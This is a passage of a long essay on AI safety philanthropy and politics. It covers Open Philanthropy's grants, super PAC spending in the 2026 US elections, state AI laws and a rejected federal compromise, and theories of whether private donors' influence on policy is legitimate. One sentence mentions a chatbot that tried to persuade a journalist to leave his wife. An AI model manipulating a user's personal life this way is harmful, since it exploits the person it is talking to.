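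The AI safety field is older than its largest funder, Open Philanthropy. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people at every mental task. The institute turned to the risks in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system might wipe out humanity. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that a few private donors supported the field modestly until 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute. By their account, Open Philanthropy started its AI programme the next year under Holden Karnofsky and had made $330 million in grants by 2023.

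Most of that money went to technical research and to people who might do it. Universities had no established programmes in the subject, so funders paid for online courses, fellowships and conferences, and often had to choose grantees who lacked the usual credentials.

Policy came later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the following months the public heard about data leaks, misinformation and a chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Officials suddenly wanted advice from a small number of experts, and Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its policy grants. Earlier grants meant the field had some experts to offer, as the arms controllers did in 1991, though its donors had not created this opening.

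Election money came last. Public First Action is a bipartisan 501(c)(4) with three linked political committees, one for each party and one for both. It had raised $80 million by June 2026 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had given $20 million of that. Anthropic's gifts to the group had reached $40 million by the election, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Guardrails Alliance, a newer group supported by tech workers, raised $11.7 million.

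*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties. Some of the money came from researchers at AI companies who gave as individuals. The total is less than a third of what Americans for Prosperity spent on the 2024 elections.

### Laws and a rejected compromise

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from enforcing their own AI laws, but 99 senators voted to remove the ban from a larger bill. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, credits popular opposition, which the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn brought to other Republicans' attention. He thinks the campaign group PauseAI contributed far less than Bannon. This account suits his argument that spontaneous support persuades senators better than organised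 support. But child safety groups and labour unions also opposed the ban, and a few AI safety organisations could hardly have produced such a lopsided vote by themselves.

Advocates played a more visible part in state laws. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Encode, a youth advocacy group, officially co-sponsored the bill, as it had a stronger one that Newsom vetoed a year earlier. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, according to WYSU (2026).

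Few voters followed either bill closely, so public pressure is a weaker explanation for what these laws contain. The laws are also modest. Leicht calls transparency rules and whistleblower protections "low-hanging fruit", and the veto in California suggests that stricter rules were much harder to enact.

In 2026 safety groups fought a federal proposal that contained much of what they wanted. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the draft as a trade. Congress would turn the most ambitious state rules into federal law, make them easier to enforce, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office. In return, federal law would preempt, or override, many state laws on AI development, a change companies had wanted for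 years.

Prominent safety groups refused the deal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has links to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption and did not mention the safety provisions. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht liked the draft, but he sets out the groups' reasons. They expected a better offer later, as public concern grew. Unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists had also helped them beat the 2025 ban, and most of these allies would never trade state laws for narrow rules on advanced AI. He thought the draft would have failed in any case, but he worried about the lesson that the next legislator considering an unusual compromise would draw from what happened to Trahan. The carbon trading campaigners had made the opposite choice in 2009 and also lost, after defending each concession to keep their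 business partners.

### The New York primary and the November elections

The most expensive race for AI political groups was the June 2026 Democratic primary for the open seat in New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future, the industry's main network of super PACs, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Smaller groups also spent money on the race, including one started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. WYSU put the total from AI and tech groups at more than $29 million.

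Bores came second to Micah Lasher, whom Leicht describes as the presumptive nominee from the start. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

Supporters of the spending can argue that it protected other candidates. In 2024 the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, made many politicians afraid to oppose it. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave money to candidates open to AI regulation, told Curi that he wanted to prevent a repeat. After the June primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that candidates who favoured AI safety rules were "far from silenced". But Leicht reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a stand on AI, because any position might bring millions of dollars in advertising into their races. Both effects are plausible, and one primary can't show which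 was larger.

In November Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. By Gage's count, super PACs that favoured regulation spent $44.4 million over the whole election cycle and industry-backed ones $27.9 million. They belonged to three main groupings:

| Network | Money from | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding the states | Lost the three competitive races it chose |
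| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding safety rules with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Leading the Future won races, but mostly in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this tactic inflates a super PAC's record. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%, having won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. Historians of philanthropy can accidentally overstate a donor's influence by studying only victories, and a super PAC can create the same bias deliberately by backing candidates who are already expected to win.

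The record of the two groups at the bottom of the table deserves similar suspicion. Gage puts it at 11 for 11, counting Senator Jon Husted twice because both groups opposed him. She also warns that most of the targets were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails opposed. A national swing to the Democrats doesn't explain his defeat, but many other things could have decided a single race.

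The results for Public First's own candidates are more informative because these candidates had the same backers. Their results still split largely by party. The four Democrats Gage names all won, and four of the five Republicans lost. If AI money had decided many of these races, party should have mattered less.

Public opinion probably did more than either side's super PACs. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office and state governor with advertisements about holding tech companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big tech companies, and its count shows only what candidates thought would work. But campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, so many must have found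 voters receptive.

Voters' complaints only partly matched the concerns of AI safety donors. The most common advertisements linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or corruption, and only some warned about the dangers of AI itself. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people said this about government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

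Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubted that AI decided people's votes outside some local contests. The two views are compatible, since an issue can help a party that was going to win anyway.

Warnings from inside the industry had an effect too. According to Curi, employees' public statements about catastrophic risk made industry money awkward for candidates to accept. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. Safety donors may deserve a little indirect credit, since they have spent years training researchers, some of whom went to work for these companies, but nobody has measured the donors' influence.

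Advocates seem to have had the most influence where few voters were watching, particularly over the wording of state bills. Their decision to wait for a better federal law also looks wiser since the election. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act early in 2027. He expects it to require testing and approval of the most powerful models and to preempt state law more narrowly. Passing it would require some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

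### Less time and a changing demand

The conservative legal movement took about forty years to get from the Horowitz Report to a secure majority on the Supreme Court. Even bioethics, which grew unusually fast, took about a decade to become a standard course in medical schools. Many AI safety donors think they have only years before AI systems become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

AI safety has something to build on, because Open Philanthropy's programme is already ten years old. But for most of that decade the programme produced technical researchers, not people who know Congress. Leicht thinks a new political group needs a record of earlier work, senior staff trusted in Washington and messages it has tested with voters. All of these take time, and he wants donors to start well before the 2028 presidential primaries.

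Some of the most admired methods are less useful on a short deadline. If a donor helps appoint a law professor this year, the professor's students may not become judges until the 2050s. Experts with a draft bill can influence legislation within weeks, as Ashton Carter's group did in November 1991, though Carter's access to senators depended on relationships that had taken years to build.

The demands of AI safety advocates are also less stable. For forty years libertarians could ask for lower taxes, and Gavi could ask for money for vaccines. Leicht points out that AI safety advocates have to keep revising what they want. Some might once have campaigned to halt development at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and others to regulate every model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He thinks either demand would be unworkable now.

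Small groups of experts cope with such changes better than large memberships do. Conservative lawyers replaced their theory of the Constitution twice, but they enjoyed arguing about legal theory. The nuclear experts adapted quickly when the Soviet Union collapsed. Leicht contrasts this with the British campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind a single demand. Afterwards, nobody could move those supporters to another cause.

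AI safety also lacks an agreed measure of progress. Environmentalists can measure water quality or carbon dioxide emissions. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits if the deaths continue. Campos and Schiff note that extinction can happen only once, so funders cannot learn from earlier cases, and even a long period without a catastrophe would not show which grants had helped. Krepon and MacArthur disagreed over a similar problem in nuclear policy, though nuclear experts could at least count warheads.

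### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Michael Horowitz warned conservative funders that business money blurred a movement's principles and weakened its moral authority. AI safety donors have a more complicated interest than the companies that paid the regional law firms. Strict rules would cost Anthropic money but might hurt its rivals more, and Leading the Future's supporters argue that regulation protects established companies. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Either an honest belief in safety or a commercial advantage could lead Anthropic to fund Public First, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

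The campaign against Trahan is some evidence that the groups are not simply working for AI companies. The industry had long asked for preemption, and an organisation linked to an Anthropic-funded network attacked a Democrat for offering it. But the groups gave up fairly little by rejecting one bargain. It would be much stronger evidence if Public First supported a rule that would badly hurt Anthropic, such as a halt to training more powerful models. The Kochs faced a comparable test over policies that would have cost Koch Industries a lot of money.

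Campos and Schiff worry that funders may be less willing to support work that AI executives would find hostile, because people who build advanced AI and people who try to make it safe often belong to the same social circles. Curi describes Coefficient Giving as having close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy's early $30 million grant to OpenAI shows how hard these relationships are to judge. Critics think the money helped the company succeed and brought dangerous AI closer. Defenders, including Dustin Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety. If OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere, the grant did little harm, but that may also have limited Open Philanthropy's influence.

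Advocates disagree about whether closeness to a company is a problem. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute between those who want developers to stop advancing AI capabilities and those who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. Someone in the second group may welcome Anthropic's money if they consider the company responsible, while someone in the first has much the same reason to refuse it as Horowitz had.

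Individuals may soon contribute much more money. Leicht expects many employees of leading AI companies to become very rich when their companies list on the stock market, and to spend some of the money on AI policy. Some of these employees want to keep the most advanced models inside the companies, others want gradual public release, and a few favour nationalisation.

These gifts would not be corporate donations, and researchers already give in ways that conflict with their employers' priorities. But an employee who keeps most of her shares would lose money if a law reduced the company's value. Horowitz's advice would be easier to follow if donors sold their shares before they gave, or let people with no stake in the industry choose the grants.

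Where a fortune came from matters less than the donor's continuing interest and control. John Olin resented regulation of his own companies, yet his foundation succeeded by supporting professors it could not direct. Moskovitz's wealth came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now funds its own super PACs to influence AI policy.

### Opponents, members and funders

Opponents of AI safety advocacy are well funded. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Koch-funded groups also oppose much AI regulation, and Trump's allies have begun to attack Anthropic and other safety advocates directly. Of the earlier efforts, the carbon trading campaign faced the most similar opposition, from companies that expected the law to cost them money. Gavi had an easier time because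 vaccine makers could profit from its success.

In 2026 the industry spent less than its opponents had feared. In July Leading the Future still had $31 million, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Safety donors have reason to be cautious about taking comfort from that, since their own spending may not have worked either. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million and says it will fight again in 2028.

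AI safety groups have public opinion on their side but few members. Campos and Schiff found that the largest AI protest movement was still very small and consisted mostly of experts. Their evidence runs only to about 2023, and public concern has grown greatly since. But opposing a local data centre does not make a voter a member of a safety group, so no group can ask her to call a senator about model testing. The Sierra Club could ask its members to call senators in the 1980s, and Americans for Prosperity can do so now.

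AI safety also has few funders, though the number is growing. Campos and Schiff cite Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto entrepreneur and major donor whose business collapsed in 2022, as proof that a field is vulnerable when it relies on a few people. MacArthur's departure from the nuclear field showed the same vulnerability, though less dramatically.

Gifts from AI company employees would give the field many new donors but would not necessarily make its income more secure. Hundreds of donors who hold shares in the same two or three companies could all become poorer in the same month.

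### Experts or a mass movement

Campos and Schiff think the AI safety field is too elite. Its founders treated AI risk as a technical problem for researchers to solve, which left ordinary people with little to do. Climate and animal welfare campaigners presented their causes as social problems from early on, and could ask supporters to march, boycott or vote.

Henry Spira spent very little money to win changes from large companies. He ran hostile advertisements and demonstrations against firms such as Revlon while talking regularly with their employees. The pressure gave the companies a reason to bargain, and they could use those conversations to reach a settlement. AI safety advocates have talked plenty with AI companies but, at least until recently, have had little means of pressuring them.

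Campos and Schiff also fault the field for failing to work with AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias and privacy invasion. Many of those researchers regard talk of extinction as a distraction. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about advanced AI, some asked why he had not spoken out two years earlier, when the company pushed out Timnit Gebru, who had criticised large language models. Yet the field's closeness to industry brought it a success that outsiders would have struggled to achieve. In 2023 the heads of nearly all the leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

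Leicht opposes building a mass movement. He wrote shortly before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that he took as a sign of what such a movement would sound like. He argued that members would need simple demands, which would soon be out of date, and that concerns about jobs, the environment or big business would gradually replace the movement's original purpose because they attract more people.

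His other objection is that a foundation's involvement can make activism look inauthentic. Politicians pay attention to a few thousand activists because they assume many other voters agree. If opponents can show that a foundation organised the activists, politicians no longer have reason to assume this, and they may also come to doubt voters whom nobody organised. He thinks the 2025 ban on state AI laws failed because senators believed the opposition was genuine.

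The two sides disagree partly about how radical activists affect moderate ones. Campos and Schiff argue that radicals can make companies more eager to deal with moderates, though they accept that the research is mixed. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public sees the two groups as separate, but doubts that it will in AI safety, where the same funders may support both.

Later events have partly supported each of them. The November results show that many people can care about AI without a movement built by safety donors, as Leicht predicted. They also show that politicians respond to that concern, as Campos and Schiff argued. The advertisements against Trahan resembled the loss of focus Leicht had feared, but they came from a Washington advocacy group rather than from protesters.

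Environmentalism is the best precedent for a mass strategy. It won major laws that rich companies opposed, and its members kept paying for it after foundations had shifted their money elsewhere. The campaign for health care reform supports a mass strategy less strongly, since nobody knows whether the law would have passed without the campaign's local organisers.

The Nunn-Lugar Act supports the case for expert-led advocacy. Experts helped pass the law, which led to the dismantling of thousands of warheads, while the Nuclear Freeze drew enormous crowds but never got its treaty. Cryonics is also a warning to experts against seeking publicity before winning over scientists in the closest fields. AI safety is in a much better position because prominent AI researchers already share its concerns.

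Americans for Prosperity falls between the two. Its headquarters could redirect millions of activists, which would suit a cause with changing demands. But it could not redirect them on trade and immigration, where many had strong opinions of their own. Voters angry about data centres may be just as hard to redirect towards the testing of AI models.

Leicht instead proposes narrower groups, each speaking for people with a particular stake, such as artists, workers or young people. His model is Encode, which has combined its identity as a youth group with work against sexual abuse material. Such groups can push for specific laws without claiming to represent a general movement.

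### One large channel or many small ones

In *The Flood*, Leicht calls for spending the money on many independent organisations with different politics, because a single recognisable network can't reach both a Republican who distrusts regulation and a left-wing populist. The Republican might listen to a national security group, while the populist might listen only to a group with no ties to AI companies.

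He also thinks concentrated spending provokes opposition. A large gift to one candidate gives the other side a reason to intervene, and that side may need much less money to cancel the gift's effect. The New York primary is consistent with this, since Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. But the result is equally consistent with other explanations, including that Lasher was the stronger candidate.

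Supporters of concentrating funding argue that larger efforts have an advantage in politics. They say that Democrats will write any serious AI law, and that no Democrat will do so against the combined wishes of unions, child safety groups, industry and the public. They conclude that donors should back the one coalition that can win and stop financing attractive alternatives that can't. Leicht takes this argument seriously but replies that extra money achieves less and less once a group has persuaded a few politicians to take up its cause.

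The Koch network is the strongest precedent for concentrated funding, since it moved faster than the scattered donors of the Democracy Alliance. But it also had far more money, and its unity did not help it keep its influence over the Republican Party.

Conservative legal donors did better when they funded a variety of efforts, because they could abandon those that failed without losing everything. Open Philanthropy's advice that right-of-centre groups need right-of-centre funders also supports variety.

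Public First tried to reach both parties through one network, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Democrats should take up AI "boldly" because most Americans disagree with Republican leaders about it. Some Democrats object that her group opposes members of their party and could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate. Most bills do need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future points out, though it has its own reason to recommend moderation.

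The contrast between the Nunn-Lugar Act and the Iran deal suggests that support from both parties is worth some compromise. An AI law would be harder to abandon than the Iran deal because Congress would have to repeal it, but a hostile administration could still enforce it weakly.

Leicht accepts that if the money is spread out, safety groups would sometimes campaign against each other and legislators might not know what the field wants. He prefers that to a firm consensus on a policy that could turn out to be wrong. He also admits that readers may find it undemocratic to worry so much about whether wealthy donors can find politicians who share their opinions. He answers that the money is coming whatever anyone thinks of it, and that it will do less damage if no single faction receives it all.

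## Whether private money should shape public policy

Leicht's answer that the money is coming anyway may help donors do less damage, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept their influence. Citizens can fairly object to how a few rich people came to set the agenda, even when the campaign is honest and the law it seeks is wise.

### The objection to donor influence

The objection has four premises:

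1. Citizens of a democracy should have roughly equal opportunities to influence decisions that bind them all.
2. Large gifts give rich people far more influence over those decisions than other citizens have.
3. Tax relief makes other taxpayers bear part of the cost.
4. Nobody can vote a donor out.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, defends all four in his book *Just Giving* (2018) and in an article drawn from it in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

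Equal opportunity allows some opinions to count more than others. An epidemiologist's opinion should count for more than most people's in a debate about vaccines. But money can determine which epidemiologists have jobs and which of them get to meet the minister.

Youde (2018), in *The role of philanthropy in international relations*, describes several ways a donor's money can become power. A donor can offer a government money on condition that it adopts a policy. A donor can also keep some questions off the agenda, or shape what other people come to want, for instance by paying for the research they learn from. This last kind of influence is the hardest to detect, because the people influenced sincerely agree with the donor. Manne's economics course for judges may have worked partly this way.

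Reich illustrates the tax premise with a $1,000 gift to a food bank in 2017. A donor on a median income would have saved $150 in tax, and a donor in the top bracket $390. People who did not itemise their deductions, about 90% of taxpayers after that year's tax reform, would have saved nothing. Tax relief for charitable gifts cost the federal government more than $50 billion in 2016. Reich would replace the deduction with a capped tax credit at the same rate for everyone.

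Donors generally get no tax relief for gifts to 501(c)(4) groups or super PACs, so the premise that taxpayers subsidize donors' influence counts against foundation grants more than against election spending. The objection to private money shaping policy can hold without that premise. As Reich says, Bill Gates would have far more influence than other citizens even if the tax system gave him nothing.

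The last premise is about accountability. A company without customers goes bankrupt, and an unpopular legislator can lose the next election, but a foundation faces neither risk. Its grantees rarely criticise it directly because they want another grant. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich, objects that this view of accountability is too formal. Nobody elects federal judges either, yet informal pressures keep the Supreme Court fairly close to public opinion.

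Unlike judges, who have to give public reasons for their decisions, foundations can reject an applicant or close a programme without explaining why. They still face some informal pressure. The Charles Koch Foundation, for example, has published some of its university agreements after years of criticism.

### Unequal influence and paternalism

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropy can harm democracy even when donors mean well and people benefit. It can give the rich control over matters citizens should decide together. It can also be paternalistic, treating the people it helps as less able than the donor to judge what is good for them.

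Her main example of unequal influence is education. In an interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022), she said the Gates Foundation had offered grants to US states applying for federal education money if they could show they were following its reform priorities. This gave a private donor a say over public education that no voter had given it, even though nobody took a bribe and everyone involved may have wanted better schools. Saunders-Hastings (2018) had already argued in *Plutocratic Philanthropy* that such influence can be undemocratic even when the donor bypasses government, for instance by giving money directly to schools.

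Paternalism concerns choices that belong to the person receiving help. Someone who gives a poor neighbour $10 worth of soap and toilet paper instead of $10 in cash may be assuming that the neighbour would waste the money. A gift in kind need not be paternalistic if the recipient couldn't buy what they want with cash, and Saunders-Hastings mentions vaccines in countries where they are hard to get. By this reasoning, much of Gavi's work isn't paternalistic, but that leaves open whether the Gates Foundation has too much influence over which vaccines poor countries can afford.

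Critics of AI safety donors mostly object to unequal influence, because the donors want laws that would affect everybody. The remedy for unequal influence is to share control more widely. Letting recipients choose for themselves addresses a different objection, paternalism.

Saunders-Hastings would allow tax deductions only for gifts without conditions. If the same principle applied to foundations' own grants, MacArthur's flexible money for nuclear organisations would pass and most earmarked grants to the WHO would fail. But a donor can gain a lot of influence through unconditional gifts by picking recipients who already agree with it, as Olin did with law professors. Reckhow (2023), reviewing the book in *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, also found it hard to see a way forward, because minimising paternalism seems to depend on donors restraining themselves and recipients turning money down.

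### Long-term experiments

Reich would keep foundations, and argues that their lack of accountability can be useful. Companies need to show results soon, and politicians who spend public money on a failed experiment may lose office. A foundation can wait decades and survive its failures, so it can try ideas that companies and politicians neglect. Voters and their representatives can then adopt the ideas that work. Reich calls this the discovery argument, and says that foundations should test projects and then seek public support for them.

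His main example is Andrew Carnegie, who helped create more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917. Towns had to contribute, usually 10% a year. When the grants stopped, people valued the libraries enough to demand that local governments take over the full cost.

Boston Review's *Watchdogging Foundations* complains that foundations' defenders keep citing the same "greatest hits" and rarely examine them rigorously. Reich himself sees good reasons to doubt that most foundations take many risks. The early AI safety grants fit his argument better than most philanthropy does, because in 2016 few companies or governments were paying for research on catastrophic risks from AI, and a donor could expect to wait years for any result.

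The discovery argument is weaker as a defence of later political work. It assumes that citizens agree on an aim, such as better schools, but don't know the best way to achieve it. The Kochs wanted to change the aim to smaller government. The argument also requires that an experiment can fail before the public commits to it. A foundation that pays researchers to develop tests for dangerous AI models meets this condition, because officials can examine the results and reject them. The argument is harder to apply to a donor who pays for advertisements in a congressional race, because that donor is trying to choose the officials who make such decisions.

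Reich also thinks the argument can't justify foundations that last forever, a point he repeated in an interview with Alliance magazine. He suggests a limit of about 100 years. Olin closed well within that limit, and the Gates Foundation plans to do the same.

### Funders on several sides

Another defence is pluralism. If many donors support many causes, they can challenge the government and each other, and no single view dominates. *Doing Good and Doing Well*, a conservative review of Saunders-Hastings's book in the Claremont Review of Books, defends voluntary giving as a check on government. Of the roughly $485 billion Americans gave to charity in 2021, two-thirds came from individuals, much of it in modest sums, and less than 20% came from large foundations.

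Most of those modest gifts went to churches and local organisations, so they do little to balance a foundation that funds national policy work. Pluralism in national policy requires funders on several sides of an issue to have comparable resources. The Claremont review claims that progressive foundations outspend conservative ones by at least 20 to 1. That ratio depends on which foundations count as progressive, and it leaves out super PACs and corporate lobbying. But if it is even roughly right, foundation funding is too lopsided for pluralism to justify foundations' influence.

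Competition between donors also helps only on questions that donors care about. Heart disease and cancer received little of the WHO's earmarked money because no large funder was much interested in them. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* allows that pluralism and discovery may somewhat reduce the harm that plutocratic institutions do to a democracy. That seems about right, since competition between billionaires is better than a monopoly but still excludes most people.

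### People without a vote

Donors who work on global health or catastrophic risk can also argue that elections leave out the people they want to help. A malaria patient in Africa can't vote on the American aid budget, and people born in 2100 can't vote on anything decided now. A donor who speaks for them may therefore make politics fairer.

Both groups need someone to speak for them, but neither chose Gates or Moskovitz or can dismiss them. People in poor countries can at least speak for themselves, and many can vote for their own governments. Saunders-Hastings thinks the greatest danger of foreign giving is that people come to depend on an outside donor for public services and lose the means to hold their own institutions accountable. A global health donor can reduce this danger by giving recipient governments and patients a real say in its programmes.

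One donor may argue that future people would want strict limits on AI, and another that they would want the wealth and medicine it could bring. People who don't exist yet can't correct either donor, so a claim to represent them should carry less weight than a claim to represent people who can object.

### Harman's assessment of the Gates Foundation

Harman (2016), in *The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and Legitimacy in Global Health Governance*, asks whether the foundation's power is legitimate, whatever good it does. A common approach, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, counts power as legitimate if people believe it is. By that standard the foundation did very well, since the press had praised Gates for years. Harman thinks this standard makes legitimacy too easy to acquire, because the foundation helps pay for the journalism and research that people use to form their opinion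 of it.

She preferred the three tests of the political theorist David Beetham:

- The powerful follow established rules.
- Beliefs shared by the powerful and by those under their power justify the rules.
- Those under the power show their consent through their actions.

Beetham calls power illegitimate when it breaks the rules. Power has a legitimacy deficit when its rules no longer match people's beliefs, and people delegitimise it when they withdraw their consent.

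Harman found that the foundation follows the rules of global health, which centre on the WHO and other UN agencies. But it also helps shape those rules through its money and partnerships, so its compliance is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. She therefore found the test of justification hard to apply.

The foundation has a kind of consent, because universities, governments and UN agencies accept its money and work with it. Harman points out that most of this consent comes from a narrow, largely American elite that benefits from the grants, and concludes that the foundation in effect buys it. She found much less evidence of consent from the people its programmes are meant to help.

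Harman then adds her own requirement, that there be evidence of open dissent. American teachers' unions had publicly fought the foundation's school reforms, while people in global health mostly complained in private. She regards this public silence as a weakness and thinks more open criticism would make the foundation more legitimate.

People also keep quiet when they are content, but Harman's comparison with the schools makes fear of losing grants a more plausible explanation for the silence, because the unions had their own income from members. Health researchers have been less quiet since 2016, as Kennedy and Thakrar's study of the WHO grants shows, so by Harman's standard the foundation's position has improved a little. The microchip rumours don't improve it, because she wants people to argue about how the foundation justifies its power, and a false story adds nothing to that argument.

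### Five questions for the four precedents

The work of Reich, Saunders-Hastings and Harman suggests five questions that outsiders can try to answer about any donor:

1. Can the public find out who is paying, and on what terms?
2. Can opponents and independent experts challenge the work openly without risking their own funding?
3. Does the donor stand to gain financially?
4. Can public bodies realistically refuse the money or the advice?
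5. If the work succeeds, does control pass to institutions that answer to the public?

| Question | Conservative legal movement | Koch-funded institutions | Nuclear arms control | Gates Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Good for foundation grants, poor for later campaigns to confirm judges | Poor at George Mason until 2018 | Mostly good, though few people knew how far Ploughshares coordinated its grantees | Good for grants, poor for meetings with ministers |
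| Open contest | Strong | Strong | Strong over Iran | Weak within global health |
| Private gain | Possible for Olin and the companies that funded the judges' course | Clear on climate policy, less so on other issues | None obvious | Little, though it has invested in companies such as Coca-Cola |
| Power to refuse | Yes for judges and leading law schools | Yes, but legislators risked a campaign against them | Yes, and governments often did | Limited for the WHO and the poorest countries |
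| Public control | Partial, because elected officials choose judges who then serve for life | Yes for laws, no for the activist network | Yes for Nunn-Lugar | Partial, as some countries now pay for their own vaccines |

The nuclear funders do best on these tests, largely because governments could ignore them. A donor can therefore pass most of the tests by having little power. The tests also don't measure whether a policy was good. The Gates Foundation does badly on open contest and on the power to refuse, yet it paid for work that probably saved many more lives than the other three movements did.

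Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* warns that public bodies may change how they make decisions in order to attract a foundation's money. A formal right to refuse a grant may be of little use to an institution that can't pay its staff without it. This problem also arose in one of the first disputes about AI safety money in Washington.

### The AI fellows in Congress

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

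Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay fellows' salaries.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He compared the programme to a hypothetical one in which AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, used a supposedly separate foundation to place foreign policy experts in Congress.

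Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund congressional fellows.

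A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 complicates this reply. Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. This suggests that the programme tended to favour people who shared the funder's interests but did not require them to agree with the funder's policies.

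The offices could have refused the fellows, and several said senior staff supervised them. But a free expert is hard to turn down when an office has few people who understand the technology. Zwetsloot said Congress would ideally have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it, and he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Permanent staff experts would satisfy Reich's wish for public control. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time.

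The programme did less well on disclosure. Horizon described its fellows on its website, but its name did not mention Open Philanthropy, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from the group.

Proposals in the wider network were also hard to challenge openly. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in a network of policy groups and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, said the proposal wasn't final and that funders did not influence its analysis. Even so, critics who hadn't seen the proposal couldn't respond to it. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who wanted Congress to deal with bias, misinformation and privacy, thought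 her side had far less money and was much less organised.

### Public First Action's undisclosed donors

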